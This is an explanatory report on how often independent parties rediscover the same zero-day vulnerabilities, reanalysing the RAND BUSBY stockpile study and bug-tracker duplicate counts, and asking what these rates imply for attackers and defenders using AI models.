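# How often independent researchers find the same zero-day vulnerability, and whether those rates predict overlap between AI systems

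## What rediscovery means and which overlap rate matters

Vulnerability rediscovery occurs when two or more parties independently find the same software vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another user's passwords or taking over a machine remotely. Researchers, criminals, intelligence agencies and software companies all look for such flaws, often in the same popular programs. Several studies have estimated how often rediscovery occurs, with results ranging from under 1 percent to about 40 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how long a period they covered.

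A zero-day is a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a fix. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities. The fix is a patch, a change to the code that the software's maker (the vendor) ships as an update. A patch protects only the people who install it, and it reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. Language models have made that comparison so fast that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Google's zero-day research team, Project Zero, considers it reasonable to approximate the delay between patch and attack as zero.

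*The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), an essay on cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, *Schneier on Security*, describes how the handling of a new vulnerability depends on who finds it. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own product quietly fixes it. An outside researcher alerts the vendor first and the public later. An intelligence agency either uses the flaw to spy or, with luck, tells the vendor. Criminals use it until a security company notices.

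Disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw, and the embargo is the period in which everyone involved keeps the report secret while the vendor prepares a fix. Researchers usually set a deadline to limit the embargo. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days, falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. Many vendors also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. Most rediscovery estimates come from the records that embargoes and bounties create. These records can include a second researcher's report of the same flaw, made while the vendor is still working on the first.

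### Heartbleed, found twice in two weeks

The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free encryption library that about half a million websites were running in 2014. An attacker could send a malformed request and get back a piece of the server's memory, including any passwords or keys in it. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and although thousands of large companies relied on the library, no one reported the flaw for two years.

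Then Neel Mehta of Google's security team found it around 21 March 2014 and reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. On the morning of 3 April, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, also found it while adding features to their own testing tools. Codenomicon reported it to a Finnish government agency that afternoon. Eronen (2014), writing from that agency in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, confirms that the firm found it independently.

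Heartbleed is a single case, so it can't establish how often rediscovery happens. Two finders discovered it within thirteen days after two years in which nobody reported it, which looks like evidence that rediscovery is common or that flaws somehow become ripe for discovery. But people remember Heartbleed partly because of that coincidence, and they rarely tell stories about flaws that had a single finder.

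The case does show how easily a rediscovery can go unrecorded. The Finnish agency spent several days reproducing the flaw and writing it up. According to a tentative timeline on the oss-sec mailing list, it told OpenSSL at about 15:30 on 7 April, and OpenSSL published its advisory at 17:27, two days earlier than planned. One participant in the discussion archived by Openwall (2014) guessed that the second report had hurried OpenSSL, because if two teams had found the flaw, attackers might have found it too. If the agency had taken two hours longer and the advisory had still come out at 17:27, OpenSSL would have received only one report before publishing.

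The observation window is the period in which someone can notice and record a second finding of the same vulnerability. It usually ends when the vendor publishes the fix. Heartbleed's window lasted six days, and its rediscovery, the most famous in the field, was recorded less than two hours before the window closed.

### Why governments wanted the number

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about Heartbleed and used it, which would make the NSA a third finder. Schneier on Security's *More on Heartbleed* (2014) reprints the official denial, in which the intelligence agencies also described their process as biased toward disclosure unless there is a clear national security or law enforcement need. In that process, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), several US agencies decide together whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for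 spying. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) notes that the VEP's existence became public after the Heartbleed allegations.

Patching a zero-day closes a way into some legitimate target, but keeping it secret leaves the government's own citizens running the vulnerable software. Some flaws are bad enough that secrecy is plainly not worth it, and Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some of these. For the rest, much depends on whether anyone else will find the flaw. *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study of rediscovery by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), argues that keeping a flaw secret carries less risk if another party is unlikely to find it.

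A VEP official with a flaw from her own government's stock therefore needs to know what share of flaws like it other people will find. Herr and colleagues give a rough example in a footnote. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Someone else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak (20 percent), and the vendor had patched it. They advise treating the figure sceptically, since nobody outside the agency knows how much of the NSA's stock the leak represented, and five is a very small number. Still, it is the right kind of rate, because it measures how much of one party's secret stock others also had.

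AI has reopened the question for a different pair of searchers, an attacker and a defender who both use AI models. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, and warns that language models have raised the risk that several parties, including malicious ones, will discover the same bug. Healey and Daniel think the coming increase in discoveries requires changes to the VEP. If the attacker and defender search the same software and the attacker's model is stronger, how much of what the attacker finds will the defender find too?

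An attacker can use the vulnerabilities it has found, except those that defenders have already found and fixed. The rate to estimate is therefore defender coverage, the share of the attacker's vulnerabilities that the defender has also found. This rate slightly overstates the defender's protection, because a shared vulnerability stays useful to the attacker until the vendor ships a patch and users install it.

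### One count, three rates

Suppose the attacker finds 300 flaws in a program, the defender finds 100, and 60 of these flaws are on both lists. Together they have found 300 + 100 − 60 = 340 distinct flaws. People could reasonably call any of the following "the overlap".

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defender coverage: share of the attacker's finds that the defender also has | 60 / 300 | 20% |
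| Share of the defender's finds that the attacker also has | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Duplicate rate: share of all distinct flaws that both parties found | 60 / 340 | 17.6% |

The attacker has lost a fifth of its stock and still has 240 flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Someone who hears "60 percent overlap" will probably think the attacker has lost more than half.

The 60 percent figure is easy to obtain by accident. A defender with a list of 100 finds naturally asks how many of them the stronger party also has, since the defender's list is the one to hand. To get from there to coverage, multiply by the ratio of the two lists: 60 percent × 100/300 = 20 percent. In general, with *A* for the attacker's finds, *D* for the defender's and *S* for the flaws on both lists,

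coverage = *S*/*A* = (*S*/*D*) × (*D*/*A*).

Coverage cannot exceed *D*/*A*, because *S* cannot be larger than *D*. A defender with 100 finds can cover at most a third of the attacker's 300, and reaches a third only if all 100 are also on the attacker's list. A better match between the lists brings coverage closer to this limit, but the defender has to find more flaws to raise the limit itself.

The ceiling matters most when the attacker is much stronger than the defender. If the attacker's model finds every flaw the defender's model finds, but ten times as many in total, the defender's model covers only 10 percent of the attacker's flaws. The defender can therefore have almost no protection even when overlap measured from the weaker side is complete. To estimate protection, defenders need to know how many flaws the attacker has found, which they normally don't.

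The duplicate rate has a different problem, which is that it has no sides. It is the share of recorded vulnerabilities that more than one party reported, and it stays the same if the attacker and defender swap places. Give the defender 300 finds and the attacker 100, still with 60 on both lists, and the duplicate rate is 17.6 percent as before, while coverage has gone from 20 percent to 60. Give each of them 200 finds and the duplicate rate is again 17.6 percent, with coverage at 30. Conversion is possible for anyone who knows the relative size of the lists. Writing *r* for the duplicate rate and *k* for *D*/*A*,

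coverage = *r*(1 + *k*)/(1 + *r*).

If *k* is unknown, the duplicate rate *r* is only a lower bound on coverage, because the attacker's list cannot be longer than the combined list.

Even the floor assumes that both parties' finds are on record, and attackers do not file bug reports. In the worked example, if the attacker reports nothing, the vendor's bug tracker contains 100 records and no duplicates, even though the attacker has also found 60 of those flaws. Published duplicate rates mostly measure overlap among people who report flaws. Applying these rates to attackers also assumes that they search in the same places, and a tracker holds little evidence about that.

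### Four choices that move a rate

Two analysts who apply the same formula to the same software can still get different rates, most obviously because they observe it for different lengths of time. Herr and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that, given long enough, several parties will find any vulnerability. If so, a rate without a time period means very little. According to Clary's summary of the 2017 RAND study of a private stock of exploits, under 1 percent of the flaws became public within ninety days, about 6 percent within a year, and 40 percent over the whole life of the collection. The yearly figure is the annual collision rate, the share of a private stockpile that others find and disclose within a year.

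For bug trackers, the window is roughly the time the vendor takes to publish a fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. If Project Zero's shorter deadlines lead vendors to patch in 30 days instead of 90, fewer second reports will arrive in time and recorded duplicates will tend to fall, even if researchers' findings overlap as much as before or more.

Severity matters too. The 12.7 percent duplicate rate that Herr and colleagues report rests almost entirely on flaws that vendors rated high or critical, partly because vendors keep better records of those. An estimate for all flaws could be higher or lower. Attackers care about an even narrower set. Suppose 30 of the 300 flaws in the worked example are each enough to take over a machine, and the defender has found 15 of them. Coverage of the dangerous flaws is then 50 percent, although overall coverage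 is still 20 percent. If the defender had found only 3 of the 30, coverage of the dangerous flaws would be 10 percent. Attackers who can chain minor flaws together complicate this, because a flaw that looks harmless on its own may be a necessary link, and patching it can break the whole exploit.

Overlap rates also depend on what counts as the same flaw. Herr and colleagues count a second find as a match if it is identical to the original or close enough to be functionally the same, which leaves room for judgment. Two searchers may report different symptoms of one mistake, or two mistakes a few lines apart. Suppose that in 20 of the 60 matches the attacker's flaw is only similar to the defender's and remains exploitable after the patch. Then the defender has covered 40 flaws, and coverage is 13.3 percent. For defender coverage, the sensible test is whether the fix for the defender's flaw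 would also stop the attacker's.

Herr and colleagues count two parties as independent even when they use the same tool, such as a fuzzer, which feeds junk data to software until it crashes. By that rule, an attacker and a defender who run the same AI model also count as rediscovering each other's flaws. That is reasonable, but their lists of flaws would probably be more alike than those of two people reading code by hand, so a rate from one setting may not apply to the other.

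The remaining choice is whether to count rediscovery by one particular rival or by anyone in the world. Adding searchers can raise coverage but not lower it. If a second defender finds 100 flaws, including 20 on the attacker's list that the first defender missed, coverage rises from 60/300 to 80/300, or 26.7 percent, and the ceiling on coverage rises too. An estimate for one weak model alone will therefore be too low if the question is about everyone who might report the flaw.

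The VEP debate mixed up these two quantities in the opposite direction. Critics of secrecy worried that Russia or China would find what the NSA had found, whereas RAND measured how often anyone made such flaws public. Clary argues that the public measure may overstate the risk from a rival agency, because spies with different needs may search different software. But a foreign service that found the same flaw would also have good reason to keep it secret, so a count of public disclosures would miss it.

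## Reading the RAND estimate from a private exploit stockpile

The best-known estimate of what share of the vulnerabilities in a secret stockpile outsiders also find comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits that one private group, which they call BUSBY to protect its anonymity, had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. They treat its stockpile as a stand-in for what a capable state might hold, because some of the group's researchers had worked for governments and governments use many of its products. More than half of the exploits attacked Microsoft, Linux, Apple or Sun/Oracle software. The records omit another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

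Here BUSBY is the attacker and everyone who publishes vulnerabilities is the defender. RAND's rates are therefore a form of defender coverage, with the world's whole public research community as the defender rather than a single rival.

### Alive, dead and neither

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documentation. For each exploit they looked for a birth date, the date BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting. They also searched public databases, mailing lists and the web for 30 to 45 minutes per vulnerability to find a death date, the date an outsider made the flaw public. They counted a flaw as dead even if someone had described it on a mailing list as an ordinary bug without noticing that it was a security problem. As of 1 March 2016, the status of the 207 exploits was as follows:

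| Status | Meaning | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Living | Nobody has published the flaw, and the vendor still maintains the product | 66 |
| Immortal | Nobody has published the flaw, and the vendor has abandoned the product, so no patch will come | 13 |
| Security patch | An outsider found the flaw, and an advisory or patch followed | 69 |
| Publicly shared | An outsider described the flaw in public without recognising it as a security problem | 6 |
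| Killed by BUSBY | BUSBY published the flaw itself | 8 |
| Code refactor | A rewrite of the code removed the flaw from current versions, apparently without anyone noticing it | 21 |
| Uncertain | The analysts could not settle the exploit's fate | 24 |

The dead categories add up to 83 of the 207 exploits, or 40.1 percent, which is the source of the 40 percent figure that people quote from this study. Eight of the 83 are not rediscoveries. BUSBY gave those flaws away for teaching or marketing, or because it expected someone else to find them soon. Outsiders found the other 75, which is 36 percent of all the exploits and 41 percent of those whose fate is known.

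The 40 percent figure is the share of a mixed-age collection of exploits that had died by one date. It is often described as the rate "over 14 years", which is easy to misread because few of the exploits had been in the stockpile for close to 14 years. BUSBY found many of them after 2008, and some were only a year or two old when the analysts stopped counting. From their survival analysis, Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders publish half of the exploits within about five years.

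### How RAND computed the annual collision rate

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a set of conference slides with the same title as the study, describes a calculation that models an organisation checking its stockpile at regular intervals. During each interval, which might be 365 days, the stockpile grows as BUSBY finds new flaws. At the end, the organisation works out what percentage of its exploits have died, discards those and carries the rest into the next interval. The collision rate is the median of these percentages.

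With 192 exploits, the median was 5.76 percent for one-year intervals (standard deviation 6.79) and 0.87 percent for 90-day intervals (standard deviation 5.3). The standard deviations are larger than the medians, which suggests that the years differed a lot, and a chart in an appendix to the study confirms this. Converting the chart's percentages back into counts gives no deaths in the first year, 6 out of 26 exploits (23 percent) in the third, 16 out of 133 (12 percent) in the eleventh and 1 out of 120 in the last. The median of the fourteen years is 5.8 percent, as published, but the mean is 8.1 percent.

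The median becomes more misleading as the interval gets shorter. If a stockpile of 20 exploits loses one in each of five months of a year, the other seven months have no deaths, so the median monthly rate is zero even though a quarter of the stockpile is gone. Something similar happened in the BUSBY data, where the median for 30-day intervals was exactly zero. The 0.87 percent is therefore a poor guide to the chance that an outsider will publish a given flaw within 90 days. A constant death rate that matched the study's own life expectancy would give about 3.5 percent.

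### The survival analysis

Ablon and Bogart also studied how long exploits last, using methods from medical research. They included only exploits that had a recorded birth date and were either still living or killed by outsiders. Of these 127 exploits, 63 had died.

The other 64 make the average lifetime hard to calculate. An exploit that BUSBY found in 2014 and that was still alive in 2016 had lived two years by then, but its eventual lifetime is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving out the censored exploits would bias the average towards short lives, because long-lived exploits are the most likely to be still alive. Treating the censored exploits as if they had died in 2016 would have a similar effect.

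The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each exploit only for as long as it could be observed. The study's life table does much the same thing year by year. All 127 exploits entered their first year. Outsiders published 26 of them during that year, and the data ended for another 5 before the year was over. If each of those 5 counts as half an exploit, the death rate is 26/(127 − 2.5) = 20.9 percent, and 79 percent survive. Of the 96 exploits that entered their second year, outsiders published 10 and the data ended for 7, for a death rate of 10.8 percent. Multiplying the two survival shares, 0.79 × 0.89, shows that about 71 percent last two years.

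Continuing in this way gives a median survival time of 5.07 years. A quarter of the exploits were dead by 1.51 years, and the longest-lived quarter are estimated to survive more than 9.53 years. That last number is shaky because only three exploits were still under observation after nine years.

The average lifetime is the area under the survival curve, but this curve never reaches zero because so many exploits were still alive. To estimate life expectancy, Ablon and Bogart therefore fitted an exponential model, which assumes that the hazard (the rate at which exploits that are still alive die) is the same at every age. They estimated a hazard of 0.145 a year, which gives an average lifetime of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, although in places they mistakenly write as if any given exploit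 will live between 5.39 and 8.84 years. Individual lifetimes vary far more widely, and a quarter of the exploits died within 1.51 years.

### What the lifetimes imply per year

Each of these figures can be turned into a yearly death rate, and none of them comes out near 5.76 percent.

| Starting point | Calculation | Share that outsiders publish per year |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 6.9 years | 1 − e^(−1/6.9) | 13.5% |
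| Half dead by 5.07 years | 1 − 0.5^(1/5.07) | 12.8% |
| A quarter dead by 1.51 years | 1 − 0.75^(1/1.51) | 17.3% |
| Life table, first year only | 26 / 124.5 | 20.9% |
| Life table, all later years | 37 / 340.5 | 10.9% |
| Median yearly share of the stockpile | as published | 5.76% |

The 340.5 is the sum of the exploits at risk in each year after the first, with each exploit that drops out counted as half.

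Death rates seem to fall with age, from about 21 percent in the first year to about 11 percent a year afterwards. Ablon and Bogart consider the hazard roughly constant because its confidence bands are wide. But the two rates differ by about two and a half standard errors, and Ablon and Bogart also note that deaths often come within the first year. One plausible explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the easy ones die early and the remaining stock is harder to find. If so, the average lifetime is a poor predictor of how long a particular flaw will last.

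The published annual rate is less than half of 13.5 percent partly because it is a median, which discounts the years with many deaths. The denominator matters more. In a typical year only about 48 percent of the stock was living, meaning that someone might still find the flaw and the vendor might still patch it. The rest was mostly exploits for abandoned products, flaws that rewrites had already removed, and cases of unknown fate, which alone made up 17.5 percent. Few of these could ever be recorded as deaths, but they all count in the denominator. The percentages in the yearly chart imply 71 deaths over the fourteen years, 8 of them BUSBY's own disclosures. The yearly rate rises to about 10 percent if only the 63 outside deaths count and the denominator includes only those and the living exploits.

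Most of the remaining gap comes from exploits added to the stockpile partway through a year. A flaw that BUSBY found in October counts fully toward that year's stockpile, although outsiders had only three months to find it. The survival analysis counts it for only those three months.

The 13.5 percent could still be too high for a whole stockpile, since the 127 exploits leave out the abandoned, rewritten and uncertain cases. Outsiders published at least 26 of BUSBY's exploits within a year of their discovery. If they published none of the 80 exploits outside the group of 127 in that time, the first-year rate for all 207 is 12.6 percent. Adding 30 withheld exploits, and assuming that outsiders found none of them either, lowers it to 11 percent. Even with these assumptions, which favor a low rate, the chance that outsiders will publish a newly found flaw within a year is about twice the headline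 figure.

For a new flaw in software that the vendor still maintains, 20 percent in the first year is a better reading of this study than 5.76 percent. For a stockpile of older flaws that are all still usable, 11 to 14 percent a year is reasonable. The published 5.76 percent suits someone estimating how much of an entire inventory, including flaws that no longer work, they will have to discard in a typical year. The recalculated 13.5 percent is close to the 12.7 percent of Herr and colleagues, but theirs is a duplicate rate among people who report flaws, so neither figure confirms the other.

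### One secret stock against the public

Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two secret stockpiles, one belonging to a government (Blue) and one to its adversaries (Red). They could not get data on Red, so they used public disclosures instead, assuming that what happens in public groups is somewhat similar to what happens in other groups. They call this a "weak assumption."

hboeck, the blog of Hanno Böck, is harsher. In his view the study answers a different question from the one it poses, and readers of the summary, the press release or the favourable coverage would never learn this. He is right about the substitution. Ablon and Bogart describe the public overlap as a floor for the overlap with an adversary, but nothing guarantees that. Two spy agencies might hunt for the same kinds of flaw with the same techniques, which would push the overlap above the public rate. They might also stop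 searching once they have a few working exploits for a target, which would push it below. Ablon and Bogart mention both possibilities. One research team told them that others independently discovered its vulnerabilities less than once a year, though the team could only have known about the cases that came to light.

Böck also objects to the source of the data. Outsiders don't know how BUSBY selected the exploits, whether it could comment on the study before publication, or what result it hoped for. A company that deals in secret vulnerabilities has an interest in a low rediscovery rate, and other companies may have withheld their data because it looked worse. These objections are serious, and no one can resolve them while the data stay closed. However, the study's life table contains a first-year rate several times the headline rate, so if BUSBY did choose its records to make rediscovery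 look rare, it left in records that show a much higher rate.

### What the death dates leave out

Ablon and Bogart list several reasons why an outsider who finds a flaw might keep quiet, which would leave the discovery out of the data. Some researchers come from offensive work and see the value in keeping a flaw secret. Others may be saving it for a hacking contest, waiting for the vendor to drop support for the product, or avoiding a vendor that makes disclosure difficult. Vendors also fix flaws without announcing them. The study would classify all these flaws as living or, if the vendor had fixed them, perhaps as code refactors. Others therefore find BUSBY's flaws at a higher rate than they publish them, and the study offers no way to tell how much higher.

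RAND also undercounts rediscoveries because it had only the date on which each flaw became public. A 2017 critique by the security firm Risk Based Security, hosted by Flashpoint, points out that a proper analysis needs the date on which the second party found the flaw. If the second finder reports to the vendor and the embargo lasts 90 days, a flaw that becomes public on day 365 was found by day 275 at the latest. Counting deaths within a year then covers only about nine months of searching. The effect is largest for new flaws, where deaths come fastest.

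Counting exploits instead of vulnerabilities causes an error in the other direction. Ablon and Bogart count an exploit that chains several vulnerabilities as dead once an outsider publishes any one of them. Suppose an exploit needs three vulnerabilities, and outsiders have a 5 percent chance of publishing each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that the exploit dies that year is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent, nearly three times the rate for a single vulnerability. The seven exploits that combined different types of vulnerability, or fitted none of the main types, had an estimated life expectancy of 3.9 years, compared with 6.9 overall. A shorter life is what one would expect, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 9.4 years, so this is weak evidence. The attacker may also be able to replace the published vulnerability and make the exploit work again, which Ablon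 and Bogart say can be either difficult or trivial.

In a close collision, someone publishes a different flaw in the same part of the code. This happened to 24 of BUSBY's exploits. Security patches killed 13 of them, but 9 were still alive even though the vendor had patched something nearby in the code. A collision also occurred within BUSBY, when one of its analysts built three exploits for the same vulnerability and learned this only when a public advisory came out.

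Attackers also lose exploits for reasons unrelated to rediscovery. The researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits die through code churn, the routine rewriting of software, and that independent discovery by someone auditing the code is less common. BUSBY's records don't clearly support this, since they list 21 refactors and 75 outside finds, though some of those finds may have come from routine work on the code. A rewrite disables an exploit just as a patch does, at least for users on the new version. Counting both, BUSBY had lost 96 of its 207 exploits, or 46 percent, by March 2016.

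### Two readings of a low rate

Ablon and Bogart consider the overlap low and offer two explanations, which can both be true. Vulnerabilities may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people ever find any particular one.

Both explanations support keeping a flaw secret. If flaws are plentiful, patching one gives users little protection, since an attacker can use another. If flaws are hard to find, nobody else is likely to use the same one. Ablon and Bogart also give the opposing argument that when the consequences are severe, any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw may be too much, so a government should keep a flaw only if it is confident no one else will find it.

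Geer (2017), writing with Jon Callas, also suggests that vulnerabilities may be sparse in any given body of code, while the total amount of code grows so fast that flaws still far outnumber the researchers available to find them. This matters for policy because each patch to a stable program with few flaws brings it measurably closer to having none, even if software as a whole never gets there.

A low rate could also mean that the two sides were searching in different places. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who look for flaws to exploit want different flaws and use different methods than people who look for flaws to report. Fuzzers tend to find flaws near the surface of a program, while some exploit developers take pride in reading code by hand. If the two sides did search differently, a low overlap between BUSBY and the public would be weak evidence of how often two parties that search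 alike find the same flaws. The BUSBY figures do not distinguish between these explanations, because many combinations of how many flaws exist, how hard they are to find and where people look could produce the same overlap rate.

Ablon and Bogart also found no statistically significant difference in lifetime by vulnerability type, platform, source code or exploit class. Life expectancy was 6.5 years for exploits of open-source software and 6.9 years for those of closed-source software. With only 63 deaths to divide among the categories, the study could have missed real differences.

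### Bought exploits and the people who sell them

BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and none of those was still alive in 2016. Code rewrites had removed two, and the other seven had died at an average age of 521 days, or 1.4 years. Ablon and Bogart suggest this may be a reason to develop exploits in-house.

Comparing 1.4 years with 6.9 exaggerates the difference, because the 1.4 is an average over bought exploits that had already died, while the 6.9 allows for exploits still alive. A fairer comparison is with the exploits that BUSBY found itself and outsiders then killed. According to the life table, these had lived about 2.3 years on average, if each death falls in the middle of its year. The bought exploits also had less time to grow old. BUSBY acquired five of them in 2014 or later, so any of those that died before March 2016 could hardly have lasted more than two years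 in its hands. Ablon and Bogart had no record of when the original finders discovered the bought flaws, so the measured lifespans leave out the time before BUSBY acquired them. Bought exploits may well die younger, perhaps because the seller has shown them to others (one research team complained of brokers who resold exploits to several parties), but nine cases are too few to establish this.

Security practitioners disagreed about the study, and much of their disagreement came from differences in personal experience. Robert Graham, in Errata Security's *Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (2017), thought a 5 percent chance of rediscovery was about right, though he objected to the word "stockpile" as activists' language. CyberSecPolitics (2017), the blog of former NSA researcher Dave Aitel, said RAND's data matched every vulnerability researcher's gut feeling. The Risk Based Security critique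 called the rate "entirely too low even at first glance". Jericho (2024), in *Almost Zero Value in Zero Progress on Zero Days*, complained that academics still cite the study's conclusions without mentioning its critics.

A researcher's intuition is evidence about how often a patch ruins an exploit. But exploit sellers can't see secret rediscoveries any better than RAND could, so their agreement with RAND's figure doesn't support applying a rate based on public finders to hostile ones.

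The sharpest numerical challenge came from Logan Brown, chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, a firm that sells zero-days for both defence and attack. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average shelf life at closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. If exploits died at a constant rate and lasted one year on average, 63 percent of those still alive would die each year. That rate cannot describe BUSBY's stock, where 62 of the 127 exploits in the survival analysis were still alive and under observation after three years.

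Brown could still be right about his own firm's exploits. His average may come only from exploits that have died, as the 1.4-year figure does, which would explain some of the gap. His firm, Exodus, may also concentrate on products that change quickly, such as web browsers. It also shortens the life of some of its own exploits. Ablon and Bogart report that from February 2016 it disclosed the flaws in its customer feed to vendors after 90 days. Brown's other explanation was that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years. BUSBY's yearly losses don't show such a rise, at 4 percent, 4 percent and under 1 percent in the last three years, but the sensitive exploits missing from the data date mostly from those years.

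## Reading duplicate counts from browsers, Android and other bug trackers

The other main evidence comes from software vendors' records of duplicate reports. The earliest count was made in reply to an argument that looking for vulnerabilities might do no measurable good.

### Would anyone else have found it?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), imagined a well-meaning researcher who has found a flaw and must choose between reporting it and keeping quiet. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers use what the fix reveals against people who are slow to patch. If she keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it does no harm. If an attacker does find it, he uses it in secret for a while, and then it becomes public and the same wave of attacks follows. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

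*p* × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage,

where *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. At *p* = 10 percent, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. Rescorla thought even a much smaller excess unlikely, since heavy use of a secret flaw soon gives it away.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that every flaw still in a program is equally likely to be the next one found. The chance of rediscovery then depends on how fast hunters use up the pool of flaws, and the rate of discovery should fall as they do. He looked for that decline in a US government index of vulnerabilities. For single products, and for flaws introduced in a single year, he mostly found no clear decline, which would suggest a pool so large that *p* is close to zero. Across the full set of 1,391 flaws, the rate of discovery did decline with age,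 though he warned that his sampling method exaggerated this. The curve he fitted to the full set has a time constant of 48.6 months, and his formula gives a rediscovery chance of 1 − e^(−12/48.6), or 22 percent a year. People remember his analysis for the claim that rediscovery is rare, but it allows anything from almost zero to about 22 percent a year.

The weak point is the assumption that all flaws are equally likely to be found. Rescorla defended it by arguing that different researchers examine different parts of a program, but he conceded that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find and that there are many others hardly anyone will find.

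### Microsoft's credits and an early count for Chrome

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment counted rediscoveries using Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one finder. The bulletins from 2002 to 2004 covered 288 vulnerabilities, of which 182 had at least one credited finder. Ozment read the finders' own announcements and wrote to some of them to exclude people who had worked together. He confirmed independent finders for 14 vulnerabilities, or 7.7 percent of the 182. Two of the 14 had three finders each. The rate is 4.9 percent of all 288, but the 106 without a credited finder were probably found by Microsoft itself or published without warning, so a second credit was unlikely for them.

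The dates are more informative than the rate. Ozment could date the second report for only five of the 14 flaws. One came six days after the first report, and another came about 15 months after. Microsoft fixed the latter flaw three months later, so if it had patched the flaw within a year of the first report, Ozment would have recorded a single finder. Another flaw got its third report six days before the fix.

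Ozment says that Microsoft usually took less than three months to patch a flaw and rarely more than seven. But eight of his 14 rediscovered flaws took more than 90 days to patch, and three took over a year. Flaws that stay unpatched for longer have more time to be reported again, so they are over-represented among the duplicates.

Ozment's count shows that rediscovery isn't negligible, but it doesn't settle Rescorla's inequality. At *p* = 7.7 percent, the secret attacks would still have to do at least 12 times as much damage as the public ones. However, the *p* in the inequality covers the whole remaining life of a flaw, and Ozment measured only the weeks or months before a fix. He also found signs that bug hunters were depleting the flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, though a larger data set later showed that this began later and went more slowly than he had estimated.

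He suggested that people find the same flaws partly because they use similar tools and because the part of a program that matters for security may be small. Many people also start looking for similar flaws at once when someone discovers a new class of flaw or draws attention to a new kind of target. For example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries alone between August and October 2004. These factors make hunters' searches more alike than Rescorla's model assumes.

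Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found a lower rate while comparing the cost of bug bounties with the cost of hiring security staff, but later sources cite it differently. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, gives the rate as 15 of 668 Chrome vulnerabilities, or 2.25 percent, with similar rates for Firefox. Herr and colleagues cite a mean of 4.6 percent from the same paper. The figures may differ because a mean of rates for different hunters or periods need not equal the share of all flaws. The 2.25 percent figure is easier to use because it comes with a count.

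### What Herr, Schneier and Morris counted

The largest of these studies gets higher rates. These are the figures in the revised version of October 2017:

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities in sample | With at least one duplicate | Duplicate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
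| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Two-thirds of the vulnerabilities are Chrome's, so the 12.7 percent mostly reflects Chrome and, to a lesser extent, Android and Firefox. It would change if the mix of vulnerabilities changed, even if the duplicate rate in each of the four programs stayed the same.

Herr and colleagues counted a record as a duplicate if the vendor credited several parties with finding the flaw independently, or had merged the report with one from a different party. The vendor can be one of these parties. In January 2015, for example, Google found a flaw in Chrome's speech recognition code, and less than three weeks later the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on other researchers' finds and its own, reported it too. Two finds within one organisation don't count. A flaw with eleven duplicates adds as much to the rate as a flaw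 with one.

For Chrome and Firefox, Herr and his colleagues used only flaws from public releases, because test versions contain many flaws that developers fix within days. They used only flaws that the vendor had rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity flaws. Herr told CyberScoop that high and critical flaws have better records and are closer to what intelligence agencies look for. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, has seen more duplicates among less serious flaws, so a rate for all severities would probably be higher.

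Duplicate counts also depend on how each project keeps its records. A Google employee assembled the Android data by matching the company's internal tracker with the public one, which outsiders cannot repeat. For OpenSSL, the researchers took "and" between two names in a credit to mean that the finders had worked together and "&" to mean that they hadn't. OpenSSL's 3.5 percent therefore comes from two credits that used "&". Even if the punctuation is reliable, a sample of 57 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 percent, so it doesn't show that people rediscover flaws in OpenSSL less often than flaws in Chrome.

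### The correction

The first version, from July 2017, covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and concluded that independent parties found 15 to 20 percent of them at least twice within a year. For Chrome, it counted 468 duplicates among 3,397 records, or 13.8 percent.

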